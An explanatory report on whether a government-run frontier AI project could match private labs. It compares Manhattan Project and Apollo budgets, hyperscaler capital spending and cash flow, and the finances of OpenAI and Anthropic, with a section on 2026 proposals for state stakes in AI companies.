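# Could a government-run AI project match private labs in speed, computing power and funding?

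## What would a government-run AI project be?

A government-run AI project is an effort to build frontier AI, the most capable AI models of its time, in which the state directs the work and controls both the computers and the resulting models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other private companies, known as frontier labs, now do this work. They hire the researchers, raise the money, rent or build the data centers, and decide what to train and when to release it. Since 2024, a number of researchers, advisers and politicians have proposed that the United States, alone or with other democracies, take over some of that role, or have predicted that it will. Some fear that China will steal or overtake private models, while others object to a handful of executives holding so much power. A government project that fell years behind the companies would do little to address either concern, so its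 value depends largely on whether a state could work at their pace and scale.

### Forms of state control

A government agency could hire its own researchers, buy chips and train a model from scratch, probably at a national laboratory. These laboratories are federal research sites, usually owned by the Department of Energy (DOE) and run by a contractor. Private labs would keep operating and would compete with the project for staff, chips and electricity. This form of project would be the easiest to start because no company would lose its property, but it would begin without the code, data and unwritten know-how that the private labs have built up.

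A government could also nationalize the private labs in its country, which means taking them, or their key assets, into state ownership or direct state control. Researchers, trained models and computers would stay in use, and officials would decide what to do with them. Such a project would start at the frontier. Whether it stayed there would depend on the conversion, the process of turning companies into a government project, because researchers may leave and investors may stop providing money during that process.

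The government could also own the site and the machines and contract a company to run them. This arrangement has a long history in nuclear weapons work. During the Second World War, DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for the US Army in return for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. In an AI version, the government might own a data center and every model trained in it, while OpenAI or Google supplied the staff and the methods. Contractors run all but one of the DOE's 17 laboratories, so a laboratory's own project is hard to distinguish from a contractor's. The practical difference is whether the people doing the work come from a frontier lab.

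A government does not run an AI project just by buying AI or owning shares in an AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. As a customer, the department could switch suppliers, but it had no say in what Anthropic trained next. Similarly, the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but Intel's own managers still run the company.

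Soft nationalization is the middle case, in which labs stay privately owned but the state gains growing control over them through contracts, rules, shareholdings or legal orders. By the summer of 2026 the United States had taken some steps toward this. Anthropic kept two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, switched off worldwide for most of June under the first US export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A state with such powers can stop a release, but it still does not choose the research, own the chips or hold the model, so neither episode comes close to a government-run project.

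### Where the idea comes from

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such an effort, the idea reached the mainstream in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across all mental tasks, and then superintelligence, which would be much smarter than people.

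He expects a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, similar to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would join more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He allows for literal nationalization, but his forecast does not depend on it. Although the joint venture would be set up by contract, it would in substance be a takeover, since the state would hold the chain of command.

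Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why the government will step in. He argues that private firms cannot protect the files that make up a trained model from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should command what may become the strongest weapon in existence. He also argues that somebody will have to decide, on ambiguous evidence and with rivals close behind, whether to delay a training run for safety, and he trusts competing startups with that decision even less than he trusts officials. These arguments are about security and legitimacy, so a reader could accept all of them and still doubt that the project would be good at building AI.

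Aschenbrenner offers little support for that last point. He writes that Congress "will appropriate trillions for chips and power" and that the computers will be built in record time, but he gives no budget or schedule. His main evidence is that in spring 2020 Congress took only weeks to approve Covid relief worth more than a tenth of national income. But paying out relief is a different task from building power plants and data centers. His own account of the Manhattan Project also weakens his case. After Einstein's letter of 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government will be late and clumsy again, and calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question.

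Others doubt that advanced AI will need a government-run project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet none of these was the subject of a Manhattan Project. The state remains "a mere customer" for them because large-scale nationalization is expensive and the state can keep its secrets and technical edge without it. The disagreement is about whether advanced AI will resemble the bomb, a single decisive weapon, or electricity, which everyone uses and governments don't need to own.

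The proposal gained official standing on 19 November 2024 with the *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. The top recommendation of 32 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as the government technology site MeriTalk reported. The plan involves less state control than the name implies. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, so the government would be a very large customer unless the contracts also gave it control of the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the same recommendation but studies a single project under direct government control, which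 it places at the extreme end of the range of options.

### The entente

The international version of the idea comes from a separate source, the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the "entente strategy" he describes, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the lead to gain military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition. Amodei hopes the group will keep growing until its remaining opponents are better off accepting the same bargain.

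Aschenbrenner's coalition seems similar to an entente, but differs in who builds the AI. He would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and NATO allies for their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons. His allies would contribute to one state-led effort, whereas an entente could equally well rely on private labs, with governments supplying export controls, power and protection. A democratic AI push, meaning an attempt by the United States and allied democracies to reach and hold a lead in advanced AI, can therefore go ahead with or without nationalization, and its supporters disagree about whether nationalization would help.

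### The politics of 2026

In 2026, the argument in Washington was mostly about who should profit from AI. On 5 June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. He described the plan as almost "a partnership with the American public". By mid-June, the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one, according to Fortune (2026).

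Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill on 18 June that would levy a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies (Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares to block decisions it considered harmful and push for others. This would give the government more control than a passive shareholder has and come close to nationalization, though company managers would still run the labs day to day. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told Sanders in a meeting that he liked the general idea but could not support 50% (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders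 and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*).

Altman's own figure, which came out at the start of July, was 5%. OpenAI had discussed giving the government that share of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation, and wanted every leading American lab to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that a deal might need an act of Congress. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), published on 6 July. No agreement seems to have followed. Even a completed deal of this kind would have made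 the government a minority shareholder with an interest in the companies' profits, without a laboratory of its own.

At the end of October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright nationalization in a column for the news site Zeteo. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid owners heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), posted on 2 November, Ackerman clarified that he would pay the owners nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize government orders and finance industrial capacity, though it is unclear whether the law also allows confiscation.

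### What building and running a model takes

A large AI model is a program controlled by a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The computer takes a stretch of text, predicts what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In later rounds, developers reward the model for solving problems and for behaving as they want. A large training run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast links between them. The run also needs power, cooling and engineers who can keep it going when parts fail. Running the finished model, known as inference, uses the same kinds of chips and continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

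Compute is the processing power that goes into both. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 FLOP. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward this figure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order was reversed in January 2025.

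While FLOP measure the size of a job, analysts measure the capacity of a fleet of machines in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same AI performance. An H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI training. If a large run achieves 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, 10^26 FLOP would take 30,000 H100s a little over three months, or 100,000 about a month. The conversion between chips is rough, since memory and networking also affect performance. Operators of government science computers also tend to quote speeds for higher-precision arithmetic, which are not directly comparable with AI speeds.

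Megawatts measure the electrical power a site can draw. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, the average demand of more than 100,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a megawatt powers more H100-equivalents in 2026 than it did in 2023.

A government could own enough chips to train a frontier model and still have too few to run it for wide use. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so our trillion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP for an answer of a thousand tokens. At a billion such answers a day, inference would use as much compute in 50 days as the whole training run did.

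### What it would mean to match the labs

To match the private labs, a government project would need comparable chips, models, spending and speed of progress. An agency starting from nothing would have to build up all four. A government that took over existing labs would inherit their chips and models, but would then face the difficulty of keeping up the spending and progress.

- Money per year: what the project can spend in a single year on chips, buildings, power and staff, compared with a leading lab and its backers. A ten-year total may sound enormous and still buy too little in any one year.
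- Usable compute: the H100-equivalents that the project can put to work on its own models. Chips that other agencies have booked, or that sit in small clusters far apart, add much less than their number suggests.
- Time from decision to working system: the clock starts when the president or Congress orders the project, and it runs through funding, contracts, construction and testing until the system does useful work.
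- Quality of the resulting models: how they compare with the best private models on the day they are ready. A project that takes three years to reach the frontier of its starting date has fallen three years behind.

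## Could a government spend as much as private investors do?

Supporters of a government AI project often cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo, the program that landed Americans on the Moon. Four technology companies together now spend more each month on capital expenditure (lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) than the entire Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. Whether a new program on the old scale could compete with them depends on how one converts the old budgets to 2026 terms and what one counts as private AI spending.

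### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. About 84% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The project was mostly an industrial building program, as frontier AI is today. Its cost far exceeded the original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the work effectively gave the War Department unlimited funding.

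The Congressional Research Service uses NASA's total of $19.4 billion for Apollo in fiscal years 1960 to 1973. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* has a higher figure, $25.8 billion, mainly because it includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Adding the robotic Moon probes and Project Gemini, which tested techniques for Apollo in Earth orbit, brings the total for the lunar effort to $28 billion.

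Estimates in today's dollars vary more widely. The Congressional Research Service puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, which is about $34 billion in 2026 dollars after adjusting for consumer prices. Brookings puts it at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, or about $46 billion in 2026 dollars. The estimates differ because each used a different price index to convert 1940s dollars to its base year.

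The Planetary Society puts Apollo's cost at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, using a NASA index of aerospace prices, which have risen faster than prices in general. The Congressional Research Service's narrower total of $98 billion in 2008 dollars comes to only about $150 billion when adjusted for consumer price inflation. Both figures are valid, so any estimate of what Apollo would cost today depends on which one is used.

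### Shares of the economy

Inflation-adjusted dollars measure what the programs bought. Their share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, shows how large an effort they were for the country at the time. The two measures give very different results because the American economy, adjusted for inflation, is now more than nine times as large as it was in 1944, so the same share of GDP buys far more.

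The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of GDP at their peaks, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was 1% of federal spending for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for Apollo. The Manhattan Project's share was smaller because the war had made the federal budget so large.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an essay published by the research group Epoch AI, gives the same 0.4% for the Manhattan Project but 0.8% for Apollo's peak. The 0.8% includes everything NASA spent, including science satellites, aeronautics and other work unrelated to the Moon. The 0.4% figure for Apollo counts only the $3.0 billion that the program itself received in fiscal 1966.

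Even NASA's total share of GDP depends on which accounts one uses. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's funding for 1966 as $4.5 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP. NASA's actual outlays that year, including salaries and construction, were about $5.9 billion, or close to 0.8%. So 0.8% is a fair figure for the American space program at its height, but it is about double the share spent on the Moon landings.

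Sources also disagree about when the Manhattan Project peaked, with the Congressional Research Service giving 1946 and Brookings 1944. The earlier date fits the percentages better, because a program can take 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP only if federal spending is around 40% of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945. By 1946, federal spending had fallen to about a quarter of GDP.

Neither program stayed at its peak for long. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then fell steadily. The program cost an average of $7 billion a year over 14 years, in 2008 dollars. An AI project that spent 0.4% of GDP every year for a decade would be a much larger commitment than Apollo.

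### Converting the shares into 2026 dollars

Berg and Ho converted the shares with GDP of about $30.5 trillion, which gave $122 billion a year for 0.4% and $244 billion for 0.8%. The economy has grown since then. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*, GDP in the second quarter of 2026 was running at $32.48 trillion a year. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the federal Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows that GDP in current dollars then grew at an annual rate of 6.2%, or about 1.5% in the quarter itself. That brings it to roughly $33.0 trillion:

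0.4% × $33.0 trillion ≈ $132 billion a year

0.8% × $33.0 trillion ≈ $264 billion a year

An AI project as large, relative to the economy, as Apollo or the Manhattan Project would therefore spend about $132 billion in its peak year. One that matched all of NASA's 1966 spending as a share of the economy would spend about $264 billion. The first figure is around three times the Manhattan Project's entire inflation-adjusted cost, so a promise of "a Manhattan Project for AI" could mean anything from about $40 billion in total to more than $130 billion in a single year.

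### What the companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the four largest investors among the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and data center companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their capital expenditure every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion.

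Early guidance for 2027 doesn't include figures, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely unless the AI market slows. Wall Street seems to expect something similar. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports a consensus forecast that hyperscalers will spend roughly 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025.

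These totals cover everything the companies build or buy anywhere in the world. Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, for example, included $51.1 billion for its cloud division, and much of the rest went to other businesses such as retail and delivery. Cloud spending also includes computing that has little to do with AI. Dividing such a total by US GDP therefore gives a sense of its size, but not the share of the American economy that goes into AI.

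The totals also omit some AI investment. They cover only the four companies, so they exclude spending by Oracle, xAI and the smaller cloud companies. They also include little of the spending on some of Meta's future data centers. Two projects in Louisiana and Texas are together expected to cost $41 billion. Meta is paying 20% and its partners are paying the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings when they are ready.

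An estimate that covers only the United States is much lower. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, also for Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) estimated that AI-related investment was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $255 billion a year. Her figure includes spending on computers above its earlier trend, data center construction, and networking equipment for data centers. It excludes anything that American companies build abroad. Total investment in computing infrastructure was 1.5% of GDP, from which she subtracted the 0.7% that was normal before the AI boom.

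Most of the gap between the two kinds of figure can be explained. Fitzgerald's numbers imply that the four companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is 1.7% of GDP at an annual rate. Juniewicz puts the US share of hyperscaler spending at roughly 70%, which lowers the figure to about 1.2%. Warehouses, land, ordinary cloud computing and differences in timing could account for the remaining 0.4 points.

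Roeloffs (2026) reported in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* that the research firm TS Lombard, which uses a broader definition, expects AI and data center investment to reach about 2% of US GDP in 2026. The firm attributes more than 80% of an $800 billion worldwide total to the United States. Its estimate is closer to Juniewicz's than it looks, because it covers a full year in which spending rose quickly, while Juniewicz's covers only the first three months.

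| Spending | Amount per year | Share of US GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak | $132 billion | 0.4% | One federal program, scaled to the 2026 economy |
| NASA at Apollo's peak | $264 billion | 0.8% | The whole agency, scaled to the 2026 economy |
| AI investment in early 2026, from Juniewicz | about $255 billion | 0.8% | Private investment inside the United States, above the earlier trend |
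| Four companies in 2026, from Fitzgerald | $720–740 billion | about 2.2% | All their capital expenditure, worldwide |
| Four companies in 2027, from Fitzgerald | about $1 trillion | about 3% | The same, as a forecast |

### Would an Apollo-sized program only equal what companies already spend?

In early 2026, a government program the size of all of NASA, at 0.8%, would have roughly equaled private AI investment inside the United States, also at 0.8%. A program the size of Apollo alone, at 0.4%, would have been about half that amount.

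Matching private investment has since become harder. The four companies' quarterly spending rose by almost 60% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If AI investment in the United States grew at the same rate, it reached about 1.2% of GDP by the autumn. A NASA-sized program would then have been about two-thirds as large as private investment, and an Apollo-sized one about a third. The NASA-sized program would equal roughly a quarter of the four companies' worldwide spending in 2027, and the Apollo-sized one roughly an eighth.

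However, a government project would only need to keep up with one leading lab and the companies that supply its computers, not outspend the whole industry. $132 billion is slightly less than Meta expects to spend in 2026, and $264 billion is more than Amazon expects to spend. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, they will average $250 billion each, which a NASA-sized program would still roughly match.

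The government's money might also go further toward building a frontier model, because the companies use some of their computing power to serve customers. Amazon rents out much of its new capacity. Meta describes Muse, its AI agent for consumers, as very compute-intensive to run. A government that put $132 billion a year into a single project, with no customers to serve, could plausibly devote more to research and training than any one lab can today.

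On the other hand, a new agency would start with no computers, so matching a company's budget for one year would still leave the government well behind in the computers it owns. The four companies have spent more than $2 trillion on capital projects over their lifetimes, according to Fitzgerald, and a large part of that is recent. Google expects its servers to last six years, so machines from 2024 and 2025 will still be running when a government project receives its first deliveries.

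The effect of public money also depends on whether it adds to private money or replaces it. In 2025, Berg and Ho noted that $244 billion a year was in line with what American companies would spend on Nvidia's AI hardware if the existing trend continued. Their hypothetical project gets its advantage partly by combining private computers under one organization. If the government spent $264 billion and private investors withdrew a similar amount, total AI investment in the country would not rise. If both kept spending, they would compete for the same chips and push up prices, which Berg and Ho do not include in their calculation. Even a well-funded buyer has to wait for equipment. Microsoft has already cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

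### What Washington spends on AI now

Federal AI programs are tiny by comparison. The largest recent announcement concerns the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that in July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the mission and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. If those projects received the whole sum, they would average about $18 million each. At their third-quarter pace, the four companies spend $5 billion in a little over two days.

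The Genesis Mission's goals include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid, designing weapons faster and building laboratories that run themselves, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). Training a frontier model is not the mission's purpose. More than 340 organizations, including 157 companies, belong to its consortium. Microsoft is contributing $60 million, two-thirds of it in credits that researchers can use over three years for cloud computing and AI. The mission resembles a large grant program that buys AI services. To become a government-run AI project, it would need a different purpose and a far larger budget.

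Other federal budgets wouldn't add much. The Department of Energy's entire Office of Science, which pays for particle accelerators and fusion research as well as supercomputers, receives a little over $8 billion a year. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Even if the government diverted both budgets in full to a frontier AI project, they would cover about a sixth of what an Apollo-sized program needs.

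### What the federal budget could bear

The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories and research, is the closest recent example of Congress funding computing hardware on a large scale. It provided $52.7 billion over five years, or about $10.5 billion a year. An Apollo-sized AI project would cost about 12 times as much each year, far more than Congress has recently been willing to spend on technology.

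Spending on this scale would look more ordinary beside the defense budget. The United States spends roughly $900 billion to $1 trillion a year on national defense, or about 3% of GDP. An Apollo-sized AI project would cost around a seventh of that, and a NASA-sized one more than a quarter. If Congress came to see AI as mainly a military matter, it could fund the Apollo-sized project by raising defense spending or by cutting other weapons programs.

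The government would probably have to borrow the money. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) cites Congressional Budget Office figures showing that the government collected $4.8 trillion and spent $6.8 trillion in the first 11 months of that fiscal year, leaving a deficit of $2.0 trillion. An extra $132 billion would raise full-year federal spending by about 1.8%, slightly less than Apollo's 2.2% share of the budget in 1966. An extra $264 billion would raise it by about 3.6%.

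Federal finances are already weak for a time of peace and low unemployment. The deficit was 5.9% of GDP in fiscal 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). CBO expects deficits to total $24.4 trillion from 2027 to 2036 and federal debt to reach 120% of GDP by the end of 2036, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Five years of a NASA-sized project would add about $1.3 trillion, or 5%, to those deficits before interest. That would make the problem somewhat worse but would not by itself make the project unaffordable. A critic could reply that every group with an expensive proposal makes this argument, and that the deficit is large because Congress has so often accepted it.

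Matching all four companies would cost $1 trillion a year, as much as the armed forces, and without new taxes or cuts elsewhere it would increase the deficit by about half. Aschenbrenner expects trillions from Congress, which implies spending on roughly this scale unless he means a total over many years. Unlike the Covid relief he cites, an AI project would need new money every year. It is much less certain that Congress would keep providing that money than that the country could afford it.

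Allies could share the cost of a joint project. The other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies have a combined GDP of a little over $20 trillion. If each contributed 0.4% of its GDP, they would add more than $80 billion a year to America's $132 billion. The total would be close to what Amazon alone expects to spend in 2026.

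## Which money is more likely to last, public or private?

A government budget that matched Amazon's in 2027 would be of limited use if Congress halved it in 2029, because chips age and each generation of models has needed more computing power than the last. Private money could run short too. By the autumn of 2026, several of the largest spenders were paying out more cash than their businesses brought in.

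### How companies pay for AI

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for most of their building with profits from older businesses, such as advertising at Google and Meta and office software at Microsoft. They now also borrow and sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion from share sales in 2026, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

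OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on. They rent most of their computers from hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and they pay with customers' fees and investors' money. The cloud companies count on those payments when they borrow to buy chips. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of its contracted future revenue from commercial customers.

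Some suppliers also invest in their own customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic, in turn, committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia chips. Deals like this help a lab grow before revenue from customers can pay for it. But they also tie the companies' finances together, so if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose both sales and the value of its stake.

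### Has spending overtaken cash flow?

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before it invests any. Subtracting capital expenditure leaves free cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the two for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using their filings since the spring of 2023. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, so the share of cash flow that went into new equipment rose by a factor of

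1.70 / 1.23 ≈ 1.38 a year.

At that rate, companies that invest 72% of their cash flow one year would invest all of it the next. Epoch expected investment to catch up with cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on where the trend starts.

They did cross. The third-quarter figures in the table come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the companies' results.

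| Company | When Epoch AI expected it to cross | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The four companies' figures add up to about −$26 billion. Oracle is missing from the table, but Epoch found that it had already crossed, so including it would probably make the total worse. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing for all five companies to the second quarter. 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) gives a similar shortfall of $25 billion for the four big cloud companies and explains why the shortfall came early for Alphabet and Meta. Cash spending on equipment had risen 108% in a year, while operating cash flow had risen only 10.4%.

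One-off costs explain some of this. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine in the quarter and built up stocks of its own AI chips for sale. Even without the fine, the four would have been about $21 billion short. Amazon's free cash flow has been falling for longer. Its 12-month total fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March, according to The Next Web (2026), and reached −$42.4 billion in the year to September.

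These companies are still very profitable despite their negative free cash flow, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over its working life. But they now need outsiders' money to keep growing at this pace, and the outsiders have become more nervous. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, after its results. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell 7% after its own results, even though it had over $82 billion in cash and securities. 王 cites a forecast by the credit-rating agency S&P that six of the largest spenders will have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and may not recover until 2029.

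The four companies could sustain most of their spending without outside money. Their shortfall was about $25 billion in a quarter when, by Fitzgerald's count, they spent $210 billion. Without new loans or share sales, they could close the gap by cutting capital expenditure by about an eighth. They would still be spending around $700 billion a year, over five times the budget of an Apollo-sized government project. But they could not easily reach the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects for 2027. If their cash flow keeps growing at 10% a year, that would take something like $200 billion from outside.

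This estimate is somewhat generous to the companies. It leaves out dividends, and part of their cash flow is rent from labs that pay it with investors' money.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is more exposed than the hyperscalers because its revenue covers less than half of its costs. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, and the full operating loss was $13.5 billion (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026).

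OpenAI's growth then stalled. At the end of November, its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, the $130 billion on its balance sheet would last a little under three years.

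Investors are still willing to pay more for OpenAI than they did in the spring, but they have become harder to persuade. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. By October it was seeking up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had hoped for, in a round led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American firm Coatue (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). It had secured the first $11 billion by early November. In early December, Forlini reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete the round, which had shrunk to $20 billion. OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until 2027.

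Anthropic is in a much stronger position. In 2025 it took in nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and lost more than $8 billion on operations, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and lost only $693 million on operations. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The business itself generated $3.9 billion in cash, in its first half-year of positive cash flow.

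Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. This is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $10 billion, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026)). Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

On 10 November, after months of planning a public share offering, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later it settled on 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, even though American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*,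 2026). By 4 December they were 45% above the offer price.

In November, investors were still willing to give Anthropic more in a single sale than Congress gave the whole CHIPS Act. That money covers less than a sixth of the $518 billion Anthropic plans to spend, mostly on future computing capacity, and much of the rest will have to come from customers. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. The November sale supports that view, at least for Anthropic.

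### How public programs lose their money

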